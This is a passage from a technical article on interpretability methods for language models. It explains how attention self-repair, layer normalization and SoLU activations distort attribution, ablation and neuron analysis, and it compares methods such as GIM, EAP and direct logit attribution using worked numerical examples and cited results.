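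In the example with scores of 3.2, 3.2 and 0, the flatter weights are 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. The gradient for each of the first two scores rises from 0.0098 to 0.042. Multiplying by 3.2 estimates the loss from lowering a score to the third token's level:

| Scores lowered to 0 | True loss | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of the two | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Both | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

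The adjusted gradient comes close to the joint effect and is several times too large for a single score. (An exact derivative at temperature 2 would also include a factor of one half, which would halve the last column.)

The temperature of 2 can be interpreted using integrated gradients. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) attributes an attention weight to its causes by scaling all of a token's attention scores from zero to their actual values and averaging the gradient over 64 steps along the path. Halving the scores changes the weights in the same way as doubling the temperature, so the adjusted gradient is the gradient at the midpoint of this path. Applied to the output in the example, the full average would assign 0.157 to each of the two tokens, for a total equal to the true joint loss of 0.31. The midpoint alone gives 0.27.

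GIM also treats the divisor in layer normalization as a constant, and it halves gradients where the model multiplies two quantities that depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 3 × 4 = 12 and a key of 3 × 5 = 15. Their product is 180, so setting the input to zero changes the score by 180. The gradient estimate is 3 × (4 × 15 + 12 × 5) = 360, because it counts the input's effect twice, once through the query and once through the key. Halving corrects this, but it is too crude for a component that influences mainly the query or mainly the key.

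### Testing the estimate with joint ablations

Edin and colleagues looked for self-repair in trained models by starting with the top 1% of attention weights, ranked by $g_j w_j$. They kept the cases in which at least two tokens had a weight above 0.01 and the tokens' $g$ values were nearly equal, with a standard deviation below 10% of the mean. Every input contained such cases, with averages of 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

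They then ablated the two largest scores in each case, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the adjusted gradient was closer to it than the ordinary gradient was. Results were similar for models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, for ablations of three scores, and for stricter or looser limits on the differences in $g$.

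These tests support the mechanism, but they used only cases where the proposition's assumption roughly held, so they don't show how well the adjusted gradient works when the attended tokens carry partly different information.

### Results on circuits

The *MIB* benchmark tests whether the connections that a method ranks highest can carry out a task by themselves. For ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, it replaces the activations on the remaining connections with those from a contrasting prompt and measures what fraction of the full model's logit difference remains. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of this fraction against circuit size, and higher is better. A CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out connections that work against the right answer can outperform the full model.

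The table compares GIM with edge attribution patching (EAP) and its path-averaged version, EAP-IG:

| Task | Model | EAP | EAP-IG | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | GPT-2 | 1.20 | 1.85 | 2.24 |
| | Qwen-2.5 | 0.26 | 1.63 | 2.02 |
| | Gemma-2 | 1.29 | 3.20 | 3.54 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 0.85 | 2.08 | 2.54 |
| Arithmetic | Llama-3.1 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 1.09 |
| Simple multiple choice | Qwen-2.5 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 2.47 |
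| | Gemma-2 | 1.49 | 1.64 | 2.52 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.65 |
| School science, easy | Gemma-2 | 1.08 | 1.53 | 2.36 |
| | Llama-3.1 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.39 |
| School science, hard | Llama-3.1 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.65 |
| Average | | 0.93 | 1.56 | 2.13 |

GIM scores highest in every comparison here. It also outscores exact patching of one connection at a time in two of the three cases where both have scores, by 2.02 to 1.21 for names in Qwen-2.5 and by 2.47 to 0.85 for multiple choice. In GPT-2, exact patching scored slightly higher, at 2.30. Measuring each connection's separate effect exactly can therefore produce a worse circuit than an estimate that allows for interactions.

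The comparison omits some competing methods, including RelP, which *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* tested on the same benchmark. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports an ensemble of three edge-patching variants that scored 2.11 for names in GPT-2 and 1.88 in Qwen-2.5, close to GIM's results. Small differences between these scores mean little because the ensemble ran on the benchmark's private test set and GIM ran on the public one.

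GIM's advantage mostly disappears on the benchmark's other measure, which penalises a circuit for doing better than the full model as well as for doing worse. The average distance from the full model is 0.07 for both GIM and EAP-IG, and 0.08 for EAP. Because this measure ranks connections by the absolute value of their scores, Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM's strength lies in telling helpful connections from harmful ones. They object that the measure penalises methods for finding harmful connections. But a circuit that outperforms the full model isn't a faithful copy of it, so a high CPR doesn't show that GIM reproduces the model's behaviour more closely.

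### How much each part of GIM contributes

Edin and colleagues tested GIM's three parts on a cheaper task, ranking the words of a prompt. They measured the average relative drop in the model's output as they replaced the highest-ranked tokens one after another with blank space. The table averages their results over five models and six datasets:

| Part | GIM without this part | Plain gradients with only this part |
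|---|---|---|
| Raised softmax temperature | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Constant LayerNorm divisor | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Halved gradients at products | 0.36 | 0.49 |

The complete method scores 0.67 and plain gradients score 0.38. The raised temperature adds almost nothing to this average, and by itself it slightly lowers the score. It helps a little more when the researchers replace the *lowest*-ranked tokens first. A smaller drop is better in that test, and the average drop is 0.29 with the raised temperature and 0.32 without it. Most of the gain comes from the other two parts, especially in combination.

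Self-repair may matter more for circuits, where a connection can lead only to a query or a key, than for words, which also act through their values. Edin and colleagues expect the results to carry over from words to circuits, but they didn't test GIM's parts separately on the circuit benchmark. GIM's high scores there are therefore weak evidence that correcting attention self-repair produces them.

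### Which effect should an estimate measure?

Edin and colleagues developed the temperature adjustment by trial and error. They chose a temperature of 2 based on results for Gemma-2 2B on two datasets that they also used to evaluate word rankings. In a later comparison, the best temperature varied with the model and dataset, though the differences were often small. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model on film reviews, the score was 0.68 at a temperature of 1, which amounts to no adjustment, and 0.71 at both 2 and 100. For the smaller Qwen model on the same reviews, the score fell from 0.83 at a temperature of 2 to 0.74 at 100.

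A more basic objection is that GIM doesn't estimate what activation patching measures. *When Attribution Patching Lies* compared GIM's estimates with the true effects of patching single attention heads. GIM was significantly less accurate than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On the name task in GPT-2, its average error for the five most important heads was 55% of the range of true effects, compared with 18% for attribution patching. Adding second derivatives of the whole downstream network in five small steps reduced the error to 3%. The test used all of GIM, so the errors don't come from the raised temperature alone. According to the paper, these errors don't invalidate GIM for finding circuits, which is a different aim.

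Edin and colleagues defend measuring the joint effect with an example from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers shoot a prisoner, and either shot would be fatal. Preventing one soldier from firing doesn't save the prisoner, so testing each soldier separately suggests that neither caused the death. Their responsibility shows only when both shots are prevented. Edin and colleagues concede that the right quantity to measure depends on the causal question.

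The separate effect is the right one for predicting what happens when an engineer edits only one component. The joint effect is more useful for deciding which components belong in a circuit, or which ones to remove together to stop a piece of information from reaching the output. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* also warns that accurate estimates of separate effects don't guarantee a faithful circuit.

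Even a good estimate of the joint effect can miss substitutes that are inactive until something fails. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied three GPT-2 heads that copy the right name. Removing all three changed the right name's lead by only 0.28 from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensated. They prove that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have identical activations, gradients and separate ablation effects in the intact model. AtP\* scored 0.67 at identifying the backups, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Comparing its estimates before and after removing the three main heads raised the score to 0.94. Raising the softmax temperature can reveal a runner-up within the same head, but it doesn't simulate the failure of another head.

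GIM also assumes that a change reaches all the interacting scores, an assumption Edin and colleagues call naive. If an early component marks both mentions of a name as relevant, removing the component lowers both scores, and the joint effect is the right estimate. If it marks only one mention, the other still supplies the name, so GIM overstates the component's effect.

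## How layer normalization ties every component's effect to the others

Softmax makes each token's weight in an attention head depend on the other tokens' scores. Layer normalization creates a similar dependence among all the components that write to the residual stream. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the whole stream by its standard deviation, which depends on every component's output. Removing one component changes this divisor and so rescales the effect of every other component.

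### Three small cases

Two-entry vectors are enough to show the problem. Suppose a model adds up its components' output vectors, divides the sum by its Euclidean length and outputs the first entry of the result. RMSNorm performs the same division, apart from a constant factor and a learned gain, and LayerNorm also subtracts the mean first.

Suppose two components, (3, 0) and (0, 4), are added together, and the output is the first entry of the sum divided by the sum's length. The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so the output is 3/5 = 0.6. Without (0, 4), the sum is (3, 0), which has length 3, so the output is 1. The component (0, 4) therefore lowers the output by 0.4 by making the vector longer. An analyst who divides each component by 5 will conclude that (0, 4) has no effect, because its first entry is 0.

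If (3, 0) is split into (2, 0) and (1, 0), and (0, 4) is kept, the output is still 0.6. Removing (2, 0) leaves (1, 4), which has length 4.12, so the output falls to 0.24. This is a drop of 0.36 instead of the 0.40 it would be if the divisor had stayed at 5, because the smaller divisor amplifies what remains. Removing (1, 0) lowers the output by 0.15 instead of 0.20. The rescaling therefore offsets 24% of the drop from removing the smaller component and 11% of the drop from removing the larger one.

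In the most extreme case, all components point the same way. Five copies of (1, 0) add up to (5, 0), which the model divides by 5, so the output is 1. Removing any one leaves (4, 0), which the model divides by 4, so the output is still 1. Even removing four of the five would leave the output unchanged, and testing them one at a time would suggest that none of them matters.

Gradients add a further distortion. The derivative of a vector $x$ divided by its length is

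$$\frac{\partial}{\partial x}\,\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert} = \frac{1}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(I - \hat x\,\hat x^{\top}\right)$$

where $\hat x$ is $x/\lVert x\rVert$ and $I$ is the identity matrix. The bracket removes the part of any change that points along $x$, because normalization cancels a pure change of length. As Baroni and colleagues point out, the derivatives therefore vanish for a patch that is aligned with the residual stream. For the example with three components, the methods give these effects on the output:

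| Component | Divisor held at 5 | Component removed, divisor recomputed | Gradient times component |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| (1, 0) | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | −0.40 | −0.38 |
| Sum | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0 |

Only the values computed with a fixed divisor add up to the output. The gradient values add up to zero for any set of components, because scaling the whole vector up or down doesn't change the output.

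### Direct logit attribution and the true direct effect

*Direct logit attribution* (DLA) applies the fixed-divisor calculation to a real model. It estimates how much a component adds to a token's logit directly, without the help of later layers. The true *direct effect* (DE) requires subtracting the component's output $c$ from the final residual stream $r$ and normalizing again:

$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \mathrm{LN}_{\text{fixed}}(c)\, W_U, \qquad \mathrm{DE}(c) = \mathrm{LN}(r)\, W_U - \mathrm{LN}(r-c)\, W_U$$

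Here $W_U$ is the output matrix, and $\mathrm{LN}_{\text{fixed}}$ uses the divisor that the model computed for the full stream $r$. In the first example, (0, 4) has a DLA of 0 and a direct effect of −0.4.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, explain why researchers like this *frozen scale*. Treating the divisor as a constant leaves the model's output unchanged, because the constant is the same number the model would have used. It also makes normalization linear, so an analyst can apply it to each component separately and add up the results. He, Ge and colleagues also freeze the normalizations inside the network, which lets them trace features of a small transformer trained on the board game Othello back to earlier features.

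Baroni and colleagues measured how far DLA is from the direct effect in GPT-2 Small. They computed both for every attention head on 1,000 texts of 512 tokens, using the logit of the correct next token. They then divided the average absolute difference by the average size of the direct effect:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\sum_i \lvert \mathrm{DLA}_i - \mathrm{DE}_i\rvert}{\sum_i \lvert \mathrm{DE}_i\rvert}$$

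The error was 49% in the original model, 58% after ordinary fine-tuning, and zero in a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. The 95% confidence intervals for the first two figures overlap widely (30–66% and 39–75%), so ordinary fine-tuning may not have made DLA any worse. The zero follows from the algebra, since a constant divisor makes the two formulas identical.

DLA may still rank the heads correctly despite an error of 49%. The figure averages over all heads, including many that write little in the direction of the correct token and affect its logit mostly through the divisor, as (0, 4) does. Some of the error may also be harmless, because rescaling the stream can shift all logits by the same amount. Softmax cancels that shift, but a comparison based on a single logit would still count it. Measuring the error in logit differences would show how much of it affects the model's choice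 between two answers.

A component's direct effect also excludes any changes it causes in the outputs of later components, whereas the effect of an ablation includes them. So a head that passes information to later heads can have a small direct effect and still be essential.

### How much self-repair comes from normalization

When an ablation shortens the residual stream, the smaller divisor amplifies the remaining components and makes up for part of the loss. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, identified this as a source of self-repair. They had expected attention heads and feed-forward blocks to account for nearly all of it. If nothing else responds to the ablation, the change in a token's logit is

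$$\Delta \text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's own contribution, measured with the old divisor. Removing (2, 0) in the example gives $S/S' = 5/4.12 = 1.21$. The first term is then 0.21 × 0.6 = 0.13 and the second is 1.21 × (−0.40) = −0.49, for a total of −0.36.

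Even a ratio of 1.02 can matter, because it multiplies the whole logit rather than just one head's contribution to it. If two tokens' logits are 10 apart, it widens the gap by 0.2. Rushing and Nanda note that a head's direct effect often counts as large once it exceeds 1.

Researchers tested attention heads in several models on general text, mainly by *resample ablation*, which replaces a head's output with its output on an unrelated text. For one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, they looked at the 2% of tokens where the head had its largest direct effect. Layer normalization's divisor shrank for 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% when they substituted the head's average output, and 100% when they substituted zeros. This is probably because a head with a large direct effect tends to agree with the other components about the next token. Its output then points partly in the same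 direction as the residual stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter.

This model runs its attention heads and feed-forward block in parallel in each layer, so only the final normalization comes after a last-layer head. Any self-repair must therefore come from the normalization's divisor. Replacing another last-layer head's output with zeros sometimes raised the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

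Rushing and Nanda's best-known figure, around 30%, is the repair due to normalization divided by the head's direct effect, although the paper elsewhere describes it as a share of all self-repair. Some of these ratios were extreme, so the researchers limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% before averaging. They acknowledge that the result could therefore mean that the repair exceeds the head's whole direct effect in about 30% of cases. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

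Later experiments found a smaller role for normalization in specific tasks. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, ablated heads that retrieve the right name in the task with John and Mary. They split the repair exactly into three parts:

$$\text{repair} = \underbrace{R}_{\text{less suppression}} + \underbrace{B}_{\text{other components}} + \underbrace{N}_{\text{final normalization}}$$

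$R$ comes from heads that normally lower the right name's logit, and lower it less when the name's signal is weaker. With the ten strongest retrieval heads of GPT-2 XL set to zero, the total repair was 0.97 logits. $R$ supplied 0.32 of this and $B$ 0.51, which leaves about 0.14, or a seventh, for normalization. Normalization's contribution never exceeded 0.21 logits, and it was slightly negative with more than about 140 heads removed.

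The total repair also depended on the model's size. Gupta and colleagues compared Pythia models at the same initial loss of 0.5 logits. The 410-million-parameter model made up for slightly more than the whole loss, while in the 12-billion-parameter model, 0.38 logits of the loss remained. On this task, at least, ablation hides less of a component's contribution in larger models.

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested whether normalization could explain self-repair in models that judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carry about half of the verdict. The researchers replaced these neurons' activations with the values for the opposite verdict, or with exaggerated versions of them. Some later neurons that had opposed the correct verdict then began to support it. Rescaling can't explain this, because multiplying a contribution by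 a positive number never changes its sign. In three neurons, one each from a Llama, a Gemma and a Qwen model, normalization accounted for at most 4.5% of the change, and in half of the measurements its effect would have been opposite to the observed change.

That result doesn't apply to ordinary ablation. Replacing an activation with its opposite need not shorten the stream, and in this experiment it sometimes lengthened it. Ahmad and colleagues accept that normalization matters when an experimenter deletes a component, and still freeze the divisor in such cases. Gong and colleagues also found that freezing normalization made GPT-2's backup heads easier to identify, so those heads were not merely an effect of rescaling.

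The studies differ too much to summarise with a single percentage. Rushing and Nanda ablated single heads on general text, Gupta and colleagues removed groups of heads on one task, and Ahmad and colleagues swapped activations instead of deleting them. Together they suggest that normalization repairs some of the damage from deletions, but that other components usually repair more.

### Removing LayerNorm from a trained model

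If layer normalization's divisor were the same for every input, direct logit attribution (DLA) would be exact and normalization would cause no self-repair. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) first achieved a constant divisor in GPT-2 Small. The idea is based on earlier measurements in which the residual stream's standard deviation varied little between tokens, except at the first position and at end-of-text markers, where it was much larger.

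Replacing every divisor with its average at once broke the model beyond recovery. Heimersheim therefore replaced them gradually:

1. Estimate the average standard deviation for each normalization from 16 texts, with a separate average for first tokens.
2. Fix the divisor in front of one feed-forward block, fine-tune the model for a few steps until it recovers, and move on to the next block.
3. Do the same for the inputs to the queries and keys, then for the inputs to the value vectors, which are more sensitive, and then for the final normalization.
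4. Remove the special treatment of first tokens and end-of-text markers.

The fine-tuning used about 500 million tokens and took around two hours on one graphics processor. The best version had a loss of 3.000 on web text, compared with 2.966 for a model fine-tuned the same way but with LayerNorm. (The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so lower is better.) On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the gap was 0.05. Heimersheim estimates that this is like shrinking the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million. That drop in performance may be acceptable in a model used for research, though not in a commercial product.

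Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2. They added a penalty during fine-tuning that keeps the standard deviations at different positions similar, since an earlier version without it had failed on larger models. Their losses on web text were:

| Model | Fine-tuned with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned without LayerNorm | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 0.067 |
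| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 0.025 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 0.014 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 0.025 |

Further fine-tuning didn't close the gap. The models were also less robust on unfamiliar text. On the full version of The Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 but a median loss of 1.09. A few sequences with control characters and other unusual tokens seem to have raised the average, since filtering out such sequences lowered it to 2.40.

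The final normalization is the hardest to remove. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) explains that it prevents a model from lowering its training loss simply by making the last residual vector longer. Without this normalization, a longer vector means larger logits, and a model that is usually right can lower its loss by becoming more certain. This may partly explain why Baroni and colleagues' models are overconfident.

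*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) removed all 25 normalizations from a GPT-2-sized model, and the loss rose by only 0.0087. The model uses sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can set attention weights to exactly zero.

These results show that a GPT-2-sized model can learn to work without normalization. The original model still depends on it, and fails if every divisor is replaced with an average before fine-tuning has adapted the weights. DLA is a milder change, because it keeps the divisor that the model computed for the particular input. Heimersheim takes the successful removal of normalization as evidence that this practice probably doesn't obscure important behaviour, but leaves open whether explanations of a model without LayerNorm also apply to the original.

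### Attribution patching was no more accurate without LayerNorm

Researchers had regarded LayerNorm as one of the main reasons why attribution patching fails. Baroni and colleagues tested this directly by comparing the method's estimates with the results of real patches in three versions of GPT-2 Small: the original, one fine-tuned with LayerNorm and one fine-tuned without it. They used 480 prompts for the name task and patched the residual stream before each layer, where the estimates are known to be especially poor.

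The estimates were about equally inaccurate in all three. Removing LayerNorm changed the total error by an average of −0.026 across layers, where positive values mean improvement, with a standard deviation of 0.082 between layers. Most of the error in this test therefore probably comes from the network's other nonlinear parts, which are the attention softmax and the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. This fits the improvement AtP\* achieved by recomputing the softmax exactly.

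The experiment covers one task, one small model and one kind of patch. A patch to the whole stream passes through every later attention head, so softmax can distort the estimate at many points. For a patch to the output of the last feed-forward block, the final LayerNorm would be the only source of error. Fine-tuning may also have changed how curved the rest of the network is.

GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, works better with a constant divisor. That doesn't contradict the finding, because GIM isn't meant to predict the effect of a single patch.

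### Growth of the residual stream with depth

A component's share of the final vector also depends on how much the other layers write. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives a simple derivation. If each of $L$ contributions $h_l$ has length 1 and their directions are random and independent, the cross terms average out to zero and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\lVert \sum_{l=1}^{L} h_l \Big\rVert^2 = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h_l\rVert^2 = L$$

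The stream's length therefore grows like $\sqrt{L}$, where $L$ is the number of contributions. After 64 contributions of length 1, the stream has length 8, so each contribution is an eighth as long as the sum. The next layer would have to write a vector of length 8 to influence the stream as much as everything before it.

The stream's length grows faster if the contributions point partly the same way. With 64 contributions of length 1 and a cosine of 0.1 between every pair, the squared length is 64 + 64 × 63 × 0.1 = 467, so the length is about 22. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) considers such alignment natural, because each layer computes its output from the stream. It also points out that a layer receives only a normalized copy of the stream and can't detect the original's length. The layer can learn to write vectors of a suitable size for the average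 token, but they will be too small or too large for tokens whose streams are unusually long or short.

Rushing and Nanda cite earlier measurements in which the stream's length grew exponentially with depth. If each attention module and feed-forward block made the stream 5% longer, it would be nearly 23 times as long as the original token vector after 64 of them. The last 14 of these modules and blocks alone would double its length.

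*Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured the length of each layer's contribution relative to the residual stream it joins. This ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the network and dropped sharply around the middle, especially for attention. Because the stream grows, a steady ratio means that the contributions grow too. A layer in the second half can therefore write a longer vector than an early layer did, even if that vector is small relative to the stream.

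These ratios compare lengths, but a short vector can still have a large influence. The output matrix can respond strongly to it, and later layers can read an early contribution before the stream has grown. In the Colosseum example, DLA could show a large value for a late head that writes "Rome" and almost nothing for an early layer that identified the city. A DLA chart can therefore look concentrated in the last layers even when the computation began much earlier.

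Developers have tried to limit the growth because it can make deep layers ineffective. *LayerRoPE* (2026) describes Layer-Norm Scaling, which multiplies each block's normalized input by $1/\sqrt{\ell+1}$ at layer $\ell$, and Peri-Norm, which normalizes each block's output before adding it to the stream. The team behind the Kimi models calls the problem "dilution", according to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026). Its solution, Attention Residuals, replaces the plain sum with softmax attention over the outputs of earlier layers. An analyst of such a model also has to account for each layer's softmax weight, and raising one layer's weight lowers the others'.

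### Which correction to use

The frozen scale and full recomputation answer different questions, and a LayerNorm-free model gives the same answer to both:

| Method | What it measures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen scale | What the component itself adds to the logits | Misses effects through the divisor |
| Full recomputation | How the output changes if only this component is missing | Understates components that point the same way, and the effects don't add up |
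| LayerNorm-free model | Both, since they coincide | Describes a fine-tuned model that may differ from the original |

Freezing the scale exaggerates concentration when some components matter mainly because they lengthen the residual stream vector. For the components (3, 0) and (0, 4), it attributes the whole output to (3, 0), although removing (3, 0) changes the output by 0.6 and removing (0, 4) changes it by 0.4. DLA also exaggerates concentration in late layers because it leaves out what early layers contribute through later ones.

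Full recomputation hides causes that several components share. Each of the five copies of (1, 0) appears to do nothing, so the decision seems to have no cause. Full recomputation can also hide real concentration. Suppose the components are (9, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first supplies 90% of the signal, but removing it lowers the output by only 29%, from 0.995 to 0.707, because normalization amplifies what remains.

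Although the loss from removing the main component understates the concentration, each component's share of the losses from the same ablations exaggerates it. Removing (1, 0) lowers the output by only 0.001, so (9, 0) accounts for 99.6% of the two losses combined, compared with 90% when the divisor is fixed.

For ablation experiments, Rushing and Nanda suggest either freezing LayerNorm or replacing the component's output with something other than zeros, since zeros change the stream's length the most. Running the same ablation with and without the final divisor frozen shows how much the final normalization compensates. For (2, 0) in the three-component example, the loss is 0.40 with the divisor frozen and 0.36 without, so normalization restores 0.04.

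## Neurons that look sparse while small activations carry hidden features

Layer normalization can also mislead researchers who study single neurons, because it can amplify activations that look too small to matter. The clearest case is Softmax Linear Units (SoLU), an activation function that the AI company Anthropic designed to make neurons easier to understand. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reports that SoLU achieved this but probably also hid other parts of the computation.

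Many neurons in language models are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. For example, one neuron in a small model responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features (properties of the input, such as "this text is in Arabic") than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several neurons.

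Two neurons can represent three features if the features' directions are 120° apart. When one feature is present with strength 1, the readings along the other two directions are −0.5, and an activation function that sets negative numbers to zero removes them. Features interfere more when several are present at once, but rare features seldom occur together. Researchers can no longer identify a single feature from a neuron's activation.

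### Making spread-out features expensive

SoLU multiplies each neuron's input by its softmax share within the layer:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x)_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}$$

The common activation function GeLU is similar, but uses a sigmoid of the neuron's own input instead of the softmax share. With SoLU, a larger input to one neuron also shrinks the outputs of the others. In Elhage and colleagues' examples, SoLU leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) nearly intact, at about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). Because a feature loses most of its strength when it is spread over many neurons, training should favour features that line up with single neurons.

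SoLU alone made the neurons look much more interpretable, but the models performed like ordinary ones 30–50% smaller, and the drop in performance was greater for larger models. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed this drop. At every size from one layer to 64 layers (about 50 billion parameters), the resulting models performed like ordinary models between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

### Why the suppression doesn't reach the next layer

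The softmax denominator is a single number that divides every entry of the vector. LayerNorm ignores the overall scale of its input, so the denominator cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{x \odot e^{x}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}\right) = \mathrm{LN}\!\left(x \odot e^{x}\right)$$

Apart from the tiny effect of $\epsilon$, the model computes exactly what it would compute with the activation function $x e^x$ and no softmax at all. But Elhage and colleagues examined the activations before the LayerNorm, where the division still makes spread-out features look weak. Two inputs to a layer with four neurons show the difference:

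| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.79, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |

After SoLU, the first neuron's activation is ten times as large for the first input as for the second. After LayerNorm, it is only 1.7 times as large. A researcher who ranks inputs by this neuron's activation before LayerNorm would find the second input far down the list and might dismiss it as noise, although the signal it sends to the next matrix is more than half as strong as the first input's.

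The numerator doesn't cancel, so some real competition between neurons remains. When two neurons have inputs of 4 and 1, the exponential widens the ratio between them from 4 to about 80, so a strong neuron still suppresses features spread across many neurons at the same token. When no neuron is strongly active, LayerNorm scales these spread-out features back up. Elhage and colleagues suggest that the model ends up with two tiers of features, of which only the features on single neurons are easy to see.

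They added the LayerNorm to steady the scale of the activations, and only later suspected that it lets superposition back in. They take the recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that models benefit from superposition. However, better-scaled activations could also explain part of the recovery, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### What the raters saw

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model at each of five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly, and marked the neuron interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

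In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60% of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of about five neurons out of the 60 rated in each model, which could easily be chance. The researchers also rated a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the other two, so some of the improvement may come from the LayerNorm rather than the softmax.

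These ratings concern only strong activations, and the hidden features should be in the weak ones. One researcher therefore looked at a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", especially in descriptions of body parts. He sorted around a thousand examples, covering a range of activation levels, by whether they fit this pattern. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it, as we would expect if LayerNorm amplifies features that SoLU had suppressed. But this was an informal check of one neuron, and the researcher knew which examples came from before the LayerNorm and which from after.

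Elhage and colleagues still considered SoLU an improvement, because it made many more features readable even if it made others harder to find. They had made almost no progress on neurons in the first layers of ordinary models, but in SoLU models they quickly found neurons for the word "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. They warned that someone who looked only at the SoLU activations could wrongly believe they understood all the features.

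In a note added after publication, the researchers said they had become more pessimistic about the rating method. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear meaning at high activation would usually have one clear meaning overall. Further experiments made them doubt this, especially for models designed to make strong activations look clean.

### From sparse neurons to sparse dictionaries

Anthropic's researchers later gave up on removing polysemantic neurons through the architecture. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that neurons were still polysemantic even in models trained so that only one neuron could be active at a time, which makes superposition impossible.

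They explain this with a model that has one on-off neuron and four equally likely features, each followed by a different next token. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and guesses among three tokens otherwise, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If it fires for both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training to predict the next token therefore favors a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to a single feature.

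Their alternative was to leave the model alone and train a separate network, a *sparse autoencoder*, to split its activations into features. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i \ge 0$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant. The list of directions is a *dictionary*, usually with far more features than $x$ has entries. A *transcoder* works the same way but predicts the output of a feed-forward block from its input.

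Only a few of the dictionary's features are active at a time because its training enforces this. An *L1 penalty* penalizes the sum of all feature strengths, while a *TopK* rule keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A sparse dictionary is therefore not evidence that the model itself uses only a few features per token.

SoLU's problem does not arise here, because the feature strengths are not normalized before they are summed. A feature with a strength of 0.1 adds a tenth of what it would add at a strength of 1. The model's later normalizations rescale the whole residual stream, but they don't selectively restore weak features. Researchers can therefore weight each example by how strongly it activates the feature. Bricken and colleagues did this for a feature that responds to Arabic script. Arabic made up 98% of the tokens that activated the feature with a strength above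 5 and 25% of those that barely activated it. Even 25% is far above Arabic's 0.13% share of the training tokens. Weighted by strength, most of the feature's activity came from Arabic text.

### What weak activations carry

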